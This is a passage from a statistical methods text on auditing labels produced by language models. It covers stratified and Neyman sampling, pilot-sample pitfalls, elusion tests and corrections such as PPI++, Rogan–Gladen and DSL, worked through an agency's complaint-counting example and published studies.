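Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, here 100 and 900. The variance is 0.01 × 0.2176/100 + 0.81 × 0.01316/900 = 0.0000336, so the standard error is 0.58 percentage points.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the variance as small as possible for a fixed total *n*. One more label in stratum *h* reduces the variance by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². If that saving were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there would improve the estimate. At the best allocation the saving therefore has the same value in every stratum. Calling that value λ gives *n*ₕ = *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/√λ, and since the labels must add up to *n*,

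*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *W*ₖ*S*ₖ.

Large strata get more labels, and so do strata whose error rate is close to 50%, where the next label is hardest to predict. For the comment run the arithmetic is:

| Model's label | *W* | *p* | *S* | *W* × *S* | Labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Complaint" | 0.1 | 32% | 0.466 | 0.0466 | 1,000 × 0.0466/0.1499 = 311 |
| "Not a complaint" | 0.9 | 1.33% | 0.115 | 0.1032 | 1,000 × 0.1032/0.1499 = 689 |
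| Sum | | | | 0.1499 | 1,000 |

Substituting the formula into the variance gives a standard error of Σ *W*ₕ*S*ₕ/√*n* = 0.1499/31.6, or 0.47 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 1,870 labels to reach the same standard error.

The best design for one measure is not the best for another. The next table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for three of them:

| Design | Labels on "complaint" | Overall error rate | Precision | Sensitivity |
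|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random | about 100 | 0.65 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Proportional strata | 100 | 0.58 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Neyman allocation | 311 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Neyman allocation makes the estimate of precision much more certain and the estimate of sensitivity slightly less so. Uncertainty about sensitivity comes almost entirely from missed complaints, and this design samples fewer of the comments labelled "not a complaint", where they are found. An agency that cared only about sensitivity would do best to read about 926 comments labelled "not a complaint" and 74 labelled "complaint", and its standard error would still be 3.7 points. The agency wants a corrected count, and the allocation of 311 and 689 is also best for that.

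The formulas can be turned around to find how many labels the agency needs. For a 95% margin of *d*, a simple random sample needs

*n*₀ = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

To estimate the overall error rate to within one point, the agency needs about 1,620 random labels, or about 860 under Neyman allocation. To estimate precision to within five points, it needs 334 labelled complaints. The size of the run makes little difference. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a linguistics paper, adjusts for it with *n* = *n*₀/(1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*), where *N* is the number of items. This formula lowers 1,616 labels to 1,613 in a run of a million and to 1,391 in a run of 10,000. The paper targets a margin of one point and reports that this typically takes 1–3% of 50,000 to 150,000 lines of text. Samples that small are enough only if the model is fairly accurate, because at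 50% accuracy *n*₀ would be 9,604.

Neyman allocation depends on error rates that the auditor doesn't yet know, but rough guesses are often good enough. If the agency guessed 20% and 3% instead of 32% and 1.33%, it would put 207 labels on the labelled complaints, and its standard error would be 0.49 points instead of 0.47.

Unequal allocation helps an auditor more when the strata differ more. Kim calculated the saving when a model's ratings help to estimate an average human rating. When the model predicted the human ratings very well in one stratum and badly in another, unequal sampling saved up to 12.9% of the human labels. With a moderate difference, it saved barely 2%. The comment run's strata differ more, and switching from proportional to Neyman allocation saves about a third of the labels. Poor allocation can waste far more labels than good allocation saves. In one of Kim's examples,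 94 well-allocated human ratings gave the same precision as 195 poorly allocated ones.

### Choosing the strata

The agency can form strata from anything it knows about every comment before sampling. To estimate the error rate more precisely, it should look for features that separate comments the model probably mislabeled from those it probably labeled correctly.

The model's confidence is an obvious candidate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested it on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Each model reported a probability that its answer was right, and the researchers divided the answers into up to five bands of confidence. They then simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.54%, using only the correct answers that each audit would have revealed. With 200 labels, the typical (root-mean-square)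 error depended on the allocation:

| Allocation across confidence bands | Typical error with 200 labels |
|---|---:|
| Equal numbers in each band | 4.56 points |
| Proportional to the size of the band | 2.46 points |
| Neyman, using the true error rates | 2.41 points |

Equal allocation did badly because most of the answers fell into one or two bands, so it used most of the labels on answers that hardly affected the total. The other gains were small. By the formula above, a simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. In the comment run, equal allocation would do better than proportional allocation because the small stratum contains most of the errors. With 500 labels in each of the two strata, the standard error would be 0.51.

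The stated probabilities were poor. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, all eight models were overconfident, by as much as 59.6 points. Estimates from the stratified samples were still right on average, because confidence only determined which group an answer belonged to, and the accuracy figures came from random sampling within the groups. Choi and colleagues tested exam questions with known answers. When a model applies a codebook, its confidence may separate right labels from wrong ones better or worse than it did on those questions.

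Disagreement between models can also define strata, with some of the labels going to items on which the models agree. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, audited 12,726 generated product records, each labelled by whether the product's description supported a stated attribute. They had seven models judge every record with three prompts each. The majority matched the existing label on 88.9% of records, and an expert decided the other 11.1%. An expert also checked 400 of the matching records:

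| Records where the majority matched the existing label | Share of them | Checked | Overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 21 judgments the same | 40.8% | 100 | 0 |
| Judgments mixed | 59.2% | 300 | 12 |

Weighting 0% and 4.0% by these shares gives an error rate of 2.37% among records the team would otherwise have assumed were correct. Including those errors lowered the estimated accuracy of the original labels from 92.6% to 90.5%. After the experts' corrections, the estimate for the released labels was 97.9%. That may be somewhat high because it assumes the unanimous records contain no errors. A sample of 100 clean records could still occur with an error rate of almost 3%, which would lower the estimate by about a point. The first expert could also see the majority's label while checking, but a second expert who couldn't would have overturned only five of the 400.

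In the earlier example, a second model has the same error rate as the first, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Crossing the two models' labels gives four strata. Neyman allocation across them would lower the standard error from 0.47 to 0.40 points, about as much as adding 440 human labels would. The second model is worth using if a million more model labels cost less than 440 careful human ones.

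Stratifying by topic and source guarantees enough labels for each group the agency wants to compare, though it hardly improves the overall estimate if error rates are similar across topics. If 2% of the comments were in Spanish, a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. The agency could draw 200 instead and give each a weight of 100. To compare the website with the phone app, it could split the 311 labelled complaints evenly between the two channels. With the earlier specificities of 98% and 95%, 21% of the website's labelled complaints and 40% of the app's are false alarms, and samples of about 155 from each would very probably show the difference.

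Stratifying by several variables can leave few audit labels for each stratum. Ten topics, two channels and two model labels make 40 strata, or 25 audit labels for each if the agency divides them evenly. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 100 labels. One of their designs had 40 strata, 30 of which got only two labels each, and halving the number of strata gave better estimates.

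### When scores misdirect the labels

Stratifying by a score is safe even if the score is bad, but using the score to decide how many labels each stratum gets is riskier. Liu and colleagues measured the difference, mainly on 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. People had judged whether the evidence each answer cited supported it, and an automatic judge had scored every answer between 0 and 1. The researchers hid the human judgments, revealed 250 at a time, and compared the resulting estimate with the average over all 1,000.

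The first design divided the answers into ten strata by score and allocated labels proportionally. For at least ten of the 19 systems, sampling without these strata more than doubled the mean squared error. The second design treated each score as the probability that a person would approve the answer, and gave more labels to strata where the scores implied more variation.

This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the best case, the human judgments did not vary within any of the five lowest-scoring strata, so the allocation rule moved labels away from answers where they would have been wasted. In the worst case, answers in the top stratum had scores of almost 1, which implied that nearly all of them were supported, but people had approved only 77%. The rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five, so its contribution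 to the uncertainty grew more than fivefold.

The same thing could happen to the agency. If its model were 99.99% confident in every "not a complaint" label and the agency trusted those scores, Neyman allocation would assign 838 audit labels to the comments the model called complaints and only 162 to the other 900,000. The standard error would be 0.83 points, which is worse than with no strata. Making the scores less extreme was usually a good precaution in the experiments, reducing the error in 20 of 27 cases. Making them more extreme increased it in 26.

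Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation within strata based on scores. In the comment run, this would give a standard error of 0.58 points, compared with 0.49 for an allocation based on a cautious guess at the error rates. Guessing is reasonable here because the two error rates are likely to differ greatly, and the agency can avoid sampling too few negatives by assuming that several percent of them are wrong.

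### Pilot samples and minimum numbers

An agency that does not know its error rates can label a small pilot sample first and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. But a small pilot can make a stratum look free of errors. If the agency reads ten comments labelled "not a complaint", it has an 87% chance of finding no errors, even though that stratum contains 12,000 misses. The estimated *S* would then be zero, and Neyman allocation would give the stratum no further labels.

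Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied the same problem in experiments with a treatment and a control group. They showed that allocation based on a small pilot can be worse than an even split, especially when the groups vary about equally or when the outcome occasionally takes extreme values. Rare labelling errors produce such extreme values, since an audit may record hundreds of zeros before a one. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) explains that the loss can be so large because the variance formula divides by a number that depends on the estimated standard deviation. An estimate close to zero can therefore make the variance very large even when the true variation is modest.

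Choi and colleagues guard against this by adding half an error and half a correct label to each stratum's pilot results. With *X* errors in *m* pilot labels, the estimated rate is (*X* + 0.5)/(*m* + 1). If the agency found three errors among ten labelled complaints and none among ten other comments, the estimates would be 32% and 4.5%. It would spread its remaining 980 labels over about 195 labelled complaints and 785 other comments. Its standard error would be about 0.50 points, no better than with the rough guess of 20% and 3% and no pilot.

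The pilot labels also need careful handling in the final estimate. The natural approach is to average all of a stratum's labels together, but this biases the result. A stratum whose pilot happens to contain no errors gets few further labels, so the lucky result keeps most of its weight. A stratum whose pilot contains many errors gets many more labels, which dilute the unlucky result. On balance the error rate comes out too low. Choi and colleagues avoid the bias by counting the pilot's errors once and projecting only the later labels onto the rest of the stratum:

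(*X* + (*N* − *m*) × later error rate) / *N*,

where *N* is the size of the stratum. In a stratum of 900,000 comments, ten pilot labels then count for only ten comments, so the agency practically throws them away.

Liu and colleagues compared these approaches when a fifth of the 250 labels went to a pilot. The unbiased estimate with pilot-based allocation didn't beat proportional sampling for any of the 19 systems. Averaging all the labels together beat it for 14, but the bias reached 1.8 points and the 95% intervals contained the truth only 75–91% of the time. Averaging the pilot-based allocation with the score-based one was more accurate for most systems, but its intervals also contained the truth too rarely. An agency that must publish a margin of error should therefore be cautious about pilots. It can plan the allocation from an earlier audit of similar comments instead, since those labels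 won't enter the new estimate.

A minimum number of labels per stratum protects against the worst allocations. Choi and colleagues require at least one, and Liu and colleagues at least two, because one label gives no information about variation. In practice the minimum should be higher. If a stratum held 10% of the comments and the agency read two of them, one error would add five points to the estimated error rate of the whole run. If it read 30, one error would add a third of a point.

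### When the coders find no errors

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the stratum has none. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* sampled labels are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari write this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For all but very small samples, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

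The table applies the rule to the 900,000 comments labelled "not a complaint". The last column assumes that the model found 68,000 complaints.

| Labels checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Complaints the model may have missed | Lowest sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 27,000 | 72% |
| 300 | 1% | 9,000 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,700 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 99% |

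Even if all 300 sampled labels are correct, the upper limit is still about 9,000 missed complaints. The agency is unlikely to get such a sample, because at the true error rate of 1.33%, a sample of 300 contains no errors less than 2% of the time. A typical sample would contain four errors, which would raise the upper limit to about 3%, or 27,000 missed complaints.

A cleverer design cannot avoid this much reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when no items were missed, any valid audit that rules out *m* misses among *N*₀ unflagged items must on average read a number of them proportional to *N*₀/*m*. That holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier results and also reads every flagged item. To show that fewer than 100 complaints were missed, the agency would have to read about 27,000 comments. Finding a feature that excludes most of the 900,000 would take less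 work, although the agency would then have to sample the excluded comments too.

The rule assumes that the coders make no mistakes. If they recognised only 80% of the complaints they read, the upper limit from 300 clean labels would be about 11,000 missed complaints, not 9,000. The rule also assumes that the agency fixed the sample size beforehand. An auditor who can stop early when the results look good needs wider limits. If the agency edits the prompt after seeing the errors, it needs a new sample.

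### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers face the same problem when they use a keyword search or classifier to find the documents relevant to a case among millions. To estimate what the search missed, they draw a random sample from the rejected documents and measure elusion, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. This sample size became so familiar that one method for deciding when to stop a review uses it as a starting point.

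However, two percentage points can be a very large margin. In the comment run the elusion is 12,000/900,000, or 1.33%. An elusion of 2% would mean 18,000 missed complaints and a sensitivity of 79%, yet a lawyer might report it as "98% of the rejected documents are irrelevant". Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a more extreme case, in which 1% of documents are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the collection, so the search may still have missed half of the relevant documents.

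*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for presenting such margins as if they applied to recall, the lawyers' word for sensitivity. According to this critique, samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents can reveal a major failure but estimate recall with a margin several times larger than advertised. In the comment run, a simple random sample of 385, which supposedly has a margin of five points, would contain about 31 complaints, so its margin for sensitivity would be nearly 13 points. With 2,399 comments, that margin would be five points instead of the advertised two.

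The elusion test still suits the agency's needs well because it puts labels where the misses are. An auditor should convert the result into a number of missed items and then into a sensitivity, and report the upper limit of each.

### Two published audits

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, applied most of these ideas to 5,018,079 police reports of road crashes in Texas. They wanted to know how many reports mentioned a pregnant person, which few do. A search for words such as "pregnan" and "trimester" flagged 6,840 reports. Jev, the decision model described earlier, confirmed 5,333 of them.

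The audit had one part for the flagged reports and another for the rest. Rafe and Das stratified the flagged reports by Jev's own probability, took extra reports from the uncertain middle of the range and weighted each sampled report by the inverse of its selection probability. Coders who couldn't see Jev's answers decided the labels for 174 of these reports. The weighted sensitivity was 99.9%, and the coders found no false positives. Because the number of reports was small, Rafe and Das let the specificity vary when they calculated the margin of error instead of fixing it at 100%.

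Jev scored a random 499,306 of the other five million reports, about one in ten, and people checked every report it scored as positive or borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The correction added 134 reports, or 2.5%, nearly all of which the word search had missed.

The unflagged reports that Jev confidently rejected had zero probability of selection, so the estimate could not include mentions that both the word list and Jev missed. This probably matters little for pregnancy, which is hard to mention without one of the listed words, but it would matter a great deal for complaints, which people can express in many ways. The agency should therefore have coders read some of the comments that every automatic check rejected.

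Corrections are sometimes much larger. Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, used language models to find scientific papers on decision trees, a type of prediction model, and to identify which of the papers' input variables fall under privacy laws. Their collection had 19,405 records from two databases, and they drew 1,000, in proportion to the size of each database. A reviewer who couldn't see the model's labels checked five steps:

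| Step | Share of the model's results the reviewer confirmed |
|---|---:|
| The paper is about decision trees | 94.1% |
| The industry is correct | 92.3% |
| The variable is a genuine input | 76.0% |
| The type of data is correct | 80.0% |
| The law covers the variable | 78.6% |

No single step looks terrible, but a result is correct only if all five steps are correct. Multiplying the shares correct at each step gives 0.415, which reduced the number of variable-law combinations from the 2,329 the model found to about 967. The multiplier removes false results but does not add missed ones, and the model had rejected about 27% of the genuine inputs at the third step.

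The sampling design suited the first step much better than the last. The model accepted inputs from only 596 of the 19,405 records, so by the audit's weights only about 25 of the 1,000 sampled papers contained any. The confirmation rate for the last step is based on about 100 combinations from those papers. Stratifying by the two databases could not prevent this. If Veskoukis and Kalles had made the 596 accepted papers a separate stratum and drawn 200 of them, they would have had about eight times as many papers for the steps where the model made most of its mistakes.

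## Correcting counts and comparisons with the audit sample

The audit covered 311 comments that the model labelled as complaints and 689 that it did not. It gave estimates of 32,154 false alarms and 11,756 missed complaints. Subtracting the false alarms from the model's count and adding the missed complaints gives 100,000 − 32,154 + 11,756 = 79,602, close to the true 80,000. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the general method for such corrections. It combines the model's labels for every item with the errors found in a random sample and gives a margin of error.

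### The model's average plus its average error

Suppose the agency has 1,000 human labels from a simple random sample. Let Ŷ be 1 for a comment that the model labels a complaint and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the same for the coders. The PPI estimate of prevalence is

(average of Ŷ over all items) + (average of *Y* − Ŷ over the audit sample).

In the comment run, the first average is 10%. A typical sample of 1,000 comments contains 32 false alarms, which count −1 each, and 12 misses, which count +1 each, so the second average is −20/1,000, or −2%. Adding the two averages gives an estimate of 8%.

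This estimate is right on average however poor the model is. Over the whole run, the average of *Y* − Ŷ is the true share of complaints minus the model's share. A random sample estimates that difference without bias, so adding the sample average to the model's share gives the true share on average. If the model labelled every comment a complaint, its share would be 100% and the sample average of *Y* − Ŷ would be minus the share of non-complaints in the sample. The estimate would then equal the share of complaints the coders found.

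A poor model can still make the estimate less precise. With a million model labels, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second average, so the standard error is the square root of the errors' variance divided by the sample size. In the comment run, that variance is 0.044 − 0.02² = 0.0436, and the standard error is 0.66 percentage points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 and a standard error of 0.86 points. If the model's labels were coin tosses, PPI's standard error would be 1.80 points, and the agency would do better to use the human labels alone.

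### Tuning the weight on the model

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, remove this danger by adding a weight λ:

(average of *Y* in the sample) + λ × (average of Ŷ over all items − average of Ŷ in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses the human labels alone. The term in brackets is zero on average because a random sample contains, on average, the same share of model-labelled complaints as the whole run. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and the auditor can choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. Ignoring the tiny uncertainty from the million model labels, the variance times the sample size is

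Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, Ŷ) + λ² Var(Ŷ) = 0.0736 − 0.12λ + 0.09λ².

This is smallest at λ = Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ) = 0.06/0.09 = 2/3, where it equals 0.0336, so the standard error falls to 0.58.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes/no labels, when model labels far outnumber human ones, the best weight λ is the model's precision minus the share of comments it labels negative that are actually complaints. Here that is 0.68 − 0.013, or about 0.67. If a sample happens to contain one model-labelled complaint too many, the coders will on average find about two thirds of a complaint too many, so the correction should remove that much.

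Suppose the sample is lopsided, and the model labelled 120 of its 1,000 comments as complaints when we would expect 100. The coders find 82 complaints among these 120 and 12 among the other 880. The human labels alone give 9.4%, which is too high because the sample has too many likely complaints. PPI gives 10% − 2.6% = 7.4%, which corrects too much. With λ = 2/3, PPI++ gives 9.4% − (2/3 × 2%) = 8.1%.

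An older method from survey sampling gives the same answer. The auditor weights the share of complaints found in each of the model's two groups by that group's share of the whole run and adds the results, which gives 0.1 × 82/120 + 0.9 × 12/880 = 8.1%. To see why the methods agree, let *a* and *b* be the shares of complaints in the model's positive and negative groups. Let *w* be the positive group's share of the sample and *W* its share of the run. Reweighting changes the estimate from *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* to *Wa* + (1 − *W*)*b*. The difference is (*W* − *w*)(*a* − *b*), which is the PPI++ correction with λ = *a* − *b*. An agency that has only yes/no labels and wants only a count therefore needs no special software.

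The Neyman allocation of 311 and 689 does better still, with a standard error of 0.47.

| Method, with 1,000 human labels | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (complaints) | Random human labels that alone would do as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.86 | ±16,800 | 1,000 |
| PPI | 0.66 | ±12,900 | 1,690 |
| PPI++ with λ = 2/3 | 0.58 | ±11,400 | 2,190 |
| Neyman strata | 0.47 | ±9,300 | 3,280 |

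Ordinary PPI beats human labels alone only when the best λ is above one half, and for rare categories it usually isn't. If 1% of comments were complaints and the model kept its sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be 20% and the best λ would also be about 0.20. Ordinary PPI would then have a standard error of 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for human labels alone and 0.29 for PPI++. PPI++ is therefore the safer default, although it hardly helps in this case.

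In practice the auditor has to estimate λ from the same sample, which introduces a small bias and some extra noise. Both shrink as the sample grows but can matter when it is small. A random sample of 100 comments would include about ten that the model labelled as complaints, so λ would depend on a precision estimate from those ten comments. The sample would also have a 30% chance of containing no missed complaints, in which case the calculated margin of error would be too small.

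The margins in the table do not allow for coders' mistakes, and Wang and Li point out that corrections of this kind cannot remove those mistakes. With the single coder who errs on 5% of comments, every method above would converge to 12.2%.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have long had another way to correct a count from an imperfect test. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation for apparent prevalence to get the true one:

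prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the comment run this is (0.10 + 0.9652 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.9652 − 1) = 0.0652/0.8152, which recovers 8% from 10%.

If the agency estimates the error rates from its 1,000 random labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 0.79 points, lower than with human labels alone but higher than with PPI. The method uses the sample only to estimate the model's error rates on complaints and non-complaints. It doesn't use the number of complaints the coders found, which is also good evidence about prevalence. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large random samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than PPI for any imperfect model that does better than chance. They also prove that a likelihood method using all the information is as precise as PPI++.

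The correction divides by *J*, the acceptance gap from the latent class models, so the estimate is unstable when *J* is small. A one-point error in the estimated specificity shifts the corrected prevalence by (1 − prevalence)/*J* points. That is 1.1 points at the comment run's *J* of 0.815, but it would be 4.6 points at a *J* of 0.2.

Chen, Lu and colleagues saw this with real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models. They used the human choices on a random 10% of comparisons as the audit sample and redrew it 1,000 times. The judges' *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46.

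| Method | Average width of the 90% interval for a win rate |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |

An interval 96 points wide covers almost every possible win rate. Intervals from the uncorrected judgments were narrow, but for some combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true value. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, but they were no improvement on using only the 41 to 49 human choices, which by the usual formula would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide.

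Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, showed when a Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the items are positive. On their Chatbot Arena data, none of seven judges met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the model.

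### Reusing an old audit

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It can work when the audit sample comes from a different collection. Suppose the agency receives another million comments next year, and 16% are complaints. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will label 16.5% as complaints. The agency has no new human labels, so it reuses the earlier audit, in which the coders labeled 8% of comments as complaints and the model labeled 10%.

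The methods differ only in the weight they put on the change in the model's share. Each estimates this year's prevalence as 8% + λ × (16.5% − 10%):

| Weight | Method | Estimated prevalence (true value 16%) |
|---:|---|---:|
| 2/3 | PPI++, tuned on last year's sample | 12.3% |
| 1 | PPI | 14.5% |
| 1.23 | Rogan–Gladen | 16.0% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the last weight. When true prevalence rises by one point, the model's share rises by only *J* points, so the correction must multiply any change in that share by 1/*J*, here 1/0.815. The weight of 2/3 suits a random sample from the same run, where any difference between the sample and the run is due to chance. In new data the difference is real, and a weight below 1/*J* understates it.

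Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They held the true share at 50% in the new data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the old sample, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. But they also held the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, and an agency cannot assume that these will stay the same. If prevalence stayed at 8% next year while specificity fell from 96.5% to 95%, the model would label 11.4% as complaints and the Rogan–Gladen correction would give 9.7%, so the agency would report a rise in complaints that had not happened. The agency cannot tell more complaints from more false alarms using model labels alone, so it should read at least a small fresh sample each year.

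Changing the model takes less work. Fiedler notes that an auditor can run the new model on comments people have already labelled and measure its errors there, provided nobody used those comments to choose the model or edit its prompt.

### Comparing groups

Corrections for comparisons need more care than corrections for counts. In the earlier example, 8% of the comments from both the website and the phone app are complaints, but the model labels 8.6% of website comments and 11.4% of app comments as complaints because its specificity is lower for the app. If the agency applied the overall error rates to both channels, Rogan–Gladen would give 6.3% and 9.7%. The false gap would grow from 2.8 points to 3.4, because the formula subtracts the same amount from both shares and then divides by 0.815. PPI with one overall correction would subtract two points from each share and leave the gap at 2.8.

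The agency must estimate the error separately for each channel. With 500 random human labels from each, the correction would average −0.6 points for the website and −3.4 for the app, bringing both average estimates to 8%. The standard error of the gap is about 1.15 points for PPI++, compared with 1.72 for human labels alone. The PPI++ margin of error, 2.2 points, is small enough to rule out the false gap of 2.8 points in a typical sample, but reducing it to one point would take about 5,000 labels in total.

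Fiedler found a worse case in biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (true value +4.8) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
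| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, with an interval far from zero. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval excluded the true value. When a judge is this close to guessing, an auditor should rely on the human labels or make no claim.

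Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group, along with the difference between groups and its confidence interval, before relying on a shared correction. This check can give a useful warning, but it would miss the agency's problem. *J* is 0.83 for the website and 0.80 for the app, a difference of only 0.03. With 500 labels per channel, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.16, so the interval would almost certainly include zero. *J* also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which does not suit a rare category. The agency should compare the average error in each channel, which is what biases the gap.

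### Regressions

The same idea extends to regressions. PPI++ fits the regression to all the machine labels and corrects it with the difference between human and machine labels in the sample. The original PPI had to test a grid of possible coefficient values, which was impractical with more than two or three predictors. In PPI++, Angelopoulos and colleagues replaced this search with a direct calculation that covers linear, logistic and similar regressions.

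Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches a similar result by building a corrected outcome for every text. Wang and Li set out the steps:

1. People label a random sample in which each text has a known probability π of selection.
2. The auditor splits the texts into five parts. For each part, a simple statistical model learns from the human labels in the other four parts to predict the human label from the language model's label and the study's predictors. No text's own human label influences its prediction.
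3. Each text gets a corrected outcome: the prediction *g*, plus (*Y* − *g*)/π if people labelled it.
4. The researcher runs the planned regression on the corrected outcomes.

Corrected outcomes can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. If 1,000 of the million comments have human labels, π is 0.001. A sampled false alarm with a prediction of 0.68 then has a corrected outcome of 0.68 − 680, or about −679, and a sampled missed complaint has one of about 987. Unsampled comments keep their predictions of 0.68 or 0.013. The extreme values make up for errors in the unsampled comments, so the corrected outcomes are right on average. Rounding them to 0 or 1 would undo the correction.

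Confidence-driven inference uses a similar formula but chooses which texts people label based on the model's stated confidence. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the model for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, a second program learns to predict the squared error from the stated confidence, and each remaining text is selected with a probability π proportional to the square root of that prediction. In the comment run, if the program predicted the squared error perfectly for the model's two groups, people would label about 350 of the texts the model called complaints, not far from the Neyman figure of 311. The final estimate weights each correction by 1/π and tunes λ as in PPI++.

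On tasks about politeness, stance and media bias, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels than the alternatives for the same precision. Gligorić and colleagues say that tuning λ ensures the result is never less accurate than human labels alone. But that guarantee is relative to an estimate from the same unevenly drawn sample, so it doesn't help when misleading confidence scores have led to the wrong texts being chosen for human labeling.

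Wang and Li tested corrections on the hate speech and protest data described earlier, with 300 and 450 human labels. The figures show how far regression coefficients typically fell from those based on all the human labels, in percentage points, across the three language models:

| Labels used in the regression | Hate speech | Protest events |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |
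| PPI with λ = 1 | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| DSL | 4.8–4.9 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Small human sample only | 5.2 | 5.2 |

DSL was better than human labels alone, and untuned PPI was worse. For protest events, however, the estimate from uncorrected labels was closer to the truth than any corrected estimate. Correction replaces a bias of unknown size with chance error, which can be larger when the bias is small. DSL has the advantage that the researcher knows how large the error is likely to be, since its 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 93–95% of the time. About 720 human labels should bring DSL's protest figure down from 4.3 to 3.4.

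Wang and Li's main finding is that corrected estimates were more accurate when they kept each language model's probability for every category instead of only its most likely category. Keeping the probabilities requires no extra human labelling. A comment the model calls a complaint with 55% probability is less likely to be one than a comment at 99%, but storing both as 1 discards that difference. In uncorrected regressions, the probabilities were better in only five of nine comparisons. After correction they were better in all nine, lowering the error by 3–21% with PPI and by 1–4% with DSL. On the protest data, DSL with probabilities needed 7–11% fewer human labels to be as accurate. For hate speech, the reduction ranged from about zero to 6%.

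Several R packages implement these corrections. According to Fang and colleagues, *ipd* corrects labels that serve as the outcome, while *dsl* and *pspa* also correct labels that serve as predictors. The agency would need *dsl* or *pspa* to study whether complaints wait longer for a reply, since uncorrected labels shrank the estimated difference in waiting time by a third.

### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

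Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test of whether corrections lead to better conclusions. In their study of LLM hacking, they compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. They chose which texts humans labeled at random, by lowest model confidence, or with the adaptive rule from confidence-driven inference. They used the human labels alone, added model labels for the remaining texts, or added model labels with a correction. For methods that used model labels, they also compared three ways of choosing the model.

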